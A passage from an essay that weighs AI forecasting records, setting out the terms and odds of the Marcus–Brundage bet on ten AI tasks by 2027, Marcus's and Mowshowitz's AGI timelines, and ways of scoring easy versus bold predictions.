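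Marcus did find a taker in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and was optimistic about AI progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published their terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, summarise it and explain its characters and plot twists.
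2. Answer similar questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the New York Times, without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
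7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Using a separate system for each of the ten tasks would not count, though some tailoring is fine. The judges will ask whether a task is feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so Brundage doesn't lose a task just because nobody has attempted it. Marcus and Brundage softened the last task after Daniel Litt raised concerns. It now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers that rely on mathematics already available in computer-checkable form, or nearly so.

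Only six of the tasks are ones Marcus and Brundage expected of ordinary adults or experts. The other four are at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do, and Brundage needs AI to do at least two of them to win. This is a much higher bar than Marcus set in 2022. An AI that could do only tasks 1, 2, 6 and 10 would have passed his earlier test for AGI with one task to spare, but would be four short here. Brundage agreed to the terms, so they aren't unfair to him, but they make it harder to say what Marcus would accept as AGI.

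Brundage also gave generous odds. He pays $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if Brundage wins. If Brundage's chance of winning is p, he breaks even when

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus's acceptance therefore shows only that he put Brundage's chance below 91%, and the two men warned readers not to infer his confidence from the odds. The money is all for charity, and both promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the result really determines who picks the charities.

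An early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance, which makes Brundage's expected loss about $16,000. Forecasters on the site also gave a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two of Marcus's proposed tests before 2030. If those are the five tests from 2022, forecasters thought Musk would have won the bet he ignored, even though they expected Marcus to beat Brundage.

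The evidence on the tasks is patchy. Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor judged him correct, finding that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the tasks.

That assessment is now a year old, and AI has since produced groundbreaking mathematics. This makes tasks 9 and 10 look much closer, though the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Proving new theorems also differs somewhat from translating other people's proofs.

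The evidence on the creative tasks is only indirect. *Hurtling through 2026*, a check on one forecaster's predictions, asked whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as the best of the genre. Two AI models consulted on the question, Sol and Fable, agreed that AI clearly could not do this yet. On programming, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* asked Claude Code to reproduce an interactive economic model and got a working interface with too many errors and gaps to use. It gave a 50% chance of success on the first try by late 2027, but coding tools improve so quickly that the test may already be out of date.

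Mowshowitz left all three wagers out of his September 2025 critique, and no verdict of his on them has come to light elsewhere.

### When each man expects AGI

In the Times essay Marcus wrote that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote". On Twitter he said that people who thought AGI was impossible and people who thought it was imminent were equally wrong. The forecaster Peter Wildeford asked what he'd say to an estimate of 4 to 15 years. Marcus answered, "8-15 and we might reach an agreement." Four years seemed "awfully unlikely" to him, because too many basic problems of cognition weren't getting attention and solutions would take time to roll out even once found.

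Mowshowitz called this highly reasonable and read it as a median of about 2036. His own median was 2031 "for a typical AGI definition", but he said he would have no right to be surprised if AGI arrived in 2028 or not for a while.

Mowshowitz inferred the 2036 figure. Marcus was saying which range he might agree to, and he may well think there is a sizeable chance that AGI will take longer than 15 years, which would make his median later. But even a median of 2040 would fall within the range that Mowshowitz had said he could see someone defending, which ran from 2028 to 2040 or beyond.

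They also agreed about the near future. Mowshowitz was willing to treat full AGI in 2026 as effectively impossible, and would have laid large odds against 2027. With only weeks left in 2026, their shared forecast for that year looks safe. They mainly disagreed about the years just after that. Mowshowitz thought it would be a large mistake to say that AGI almost certainly won't arrive within five years, and Marcus's "awfully unlikely" comes close to saying that.

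Mowshowitz mainly objected that readers were unlikely to come away from the essay thinking that machines smarter than people were only about ten years off, which he considered "crazy soon". He asked readers to imagine someone saying in 2015 that AGI was far away, 18 to 25 years off. That forecast covers the same years as Marcus's, 2033 to 2040, and in 2015 it would have sounded wild. Mowshowitz argued that if the most important event in history is likely within 15 years, governments should be preparing for it aggressively now.

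The argument works as long as preparation takes many years and is hard to do at the last minute, regardless of who is right about the median forecast for AGI. Mowshowitz endorsed AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that moving the median from 6 years to 15 changes little about what to do, while a big change in the chance of AGI within three years should change a lot.

This criticism is less effective against Marcus, who was asking for more regulation, though for other reasons. It applies much better to Sriram Krishnan, a White House official who said the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz objected that people like Krishnan rule out AGI for the next year or so and then make policy as if it were decades away. Still, the Times gave Marcus's essay a headline about a "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence, and a reader in government could easily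 have taken the essay as support for Krishnan.

One piece of Mowshowitz's arithmetic needs correcting. He asked two AI models what "remote" meant, and reported that it meant about a 2% chance in the next 16 months, "implying" 8% to 25% over five years. He didn't agree with the estimate, but thought even those odds were too high to ignore. Five years is 3.75 periods of 16 months, so at a constant rate the chance is 1 − 0.98^3.75, or about 7%. To reach 8%, the monthly risk has to rise only slightly after the first 16 months, but to reach 25%, it has to be nearly five times as high for the rest of the five years. Someone who expects AI to keep improving may well believe that, but it doesn't follow from the 2%.

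### Easy forecasts and hard ones

Many of Marcus's successes came on questions where almost everyone agreed with him. He predicted with high confidence that in 2025 copyright lawsuits would continue, power consumption would rise and AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. A reader pointed out that replacing even 5% to 10% in a single year would be massive. His lead prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2025. This contradicted Musk, but Mowshowitz noted that almost nobody's median forecast was that early.

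One way to allow for this is to score a forecast by the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and the probability others gave it. Marcus didn't publish percentages, so suppose he was 70% sure that GPT-5 wouldn't come out in 2024, which the market put at only 24%. He would score log₂(0.70/0.24), or about 1.5 points. If he was 99% sure there would be no AGI in 2025 and everyone else was 98% sure, he would score about 0.015, roughly a hundredth as much.

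Marcus's other distinctive forecasts have a mixed record. His 2022 suggestion of diminishing returns was unfashionable, and OpenAI's pretraining did slow down from 2023 to 2025 before speeding up again. He was wrong about investors in 2024. He predicted with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be the year" when major AI companies' valuations started to fall, but in September Mowshowitz observed that they were still rising.

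Short deadlines also favour a sceptic. Taylor found that most of the collected forecasts about 2025 had overestimated AI progress, although people who make bold public predictions are more likely to be optimists. Forecasts over longer periods have tended to underestimate it. In 2022 forecasters with strong track records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that such forecasters rely too heavily on the assumption that nothing ever happens. Someone who says "not this year" every year can build up a very good record while being badly wrong about the trend.

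Mowshowitz's own forecasts are harder to score than Marcus's. He gives a loosely held median of 2031 and claims no right to be surprised by 2028 or by a long delay. That is an honest way to express uncertainty, but hardly any single outcome could count against it. Marcus deserves some credit for publishing 25 dated predictions, sorted by confidence, and inviting readers to keep score.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #107* that he expected a lot of change very soon but "would still take the other side of that bet". By September he estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of production code. Taylor also scored Amodei's six-month forecast as false.

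Mowshowitz considered this an easy call and marked himself down for "hedging too much and not expressing the proper level of skepticism". He thought Amodei's mistake was probably more about how fast people would adopt the technology than how capable it was, and that readers should therefore put less weight on Anthropic's projections.
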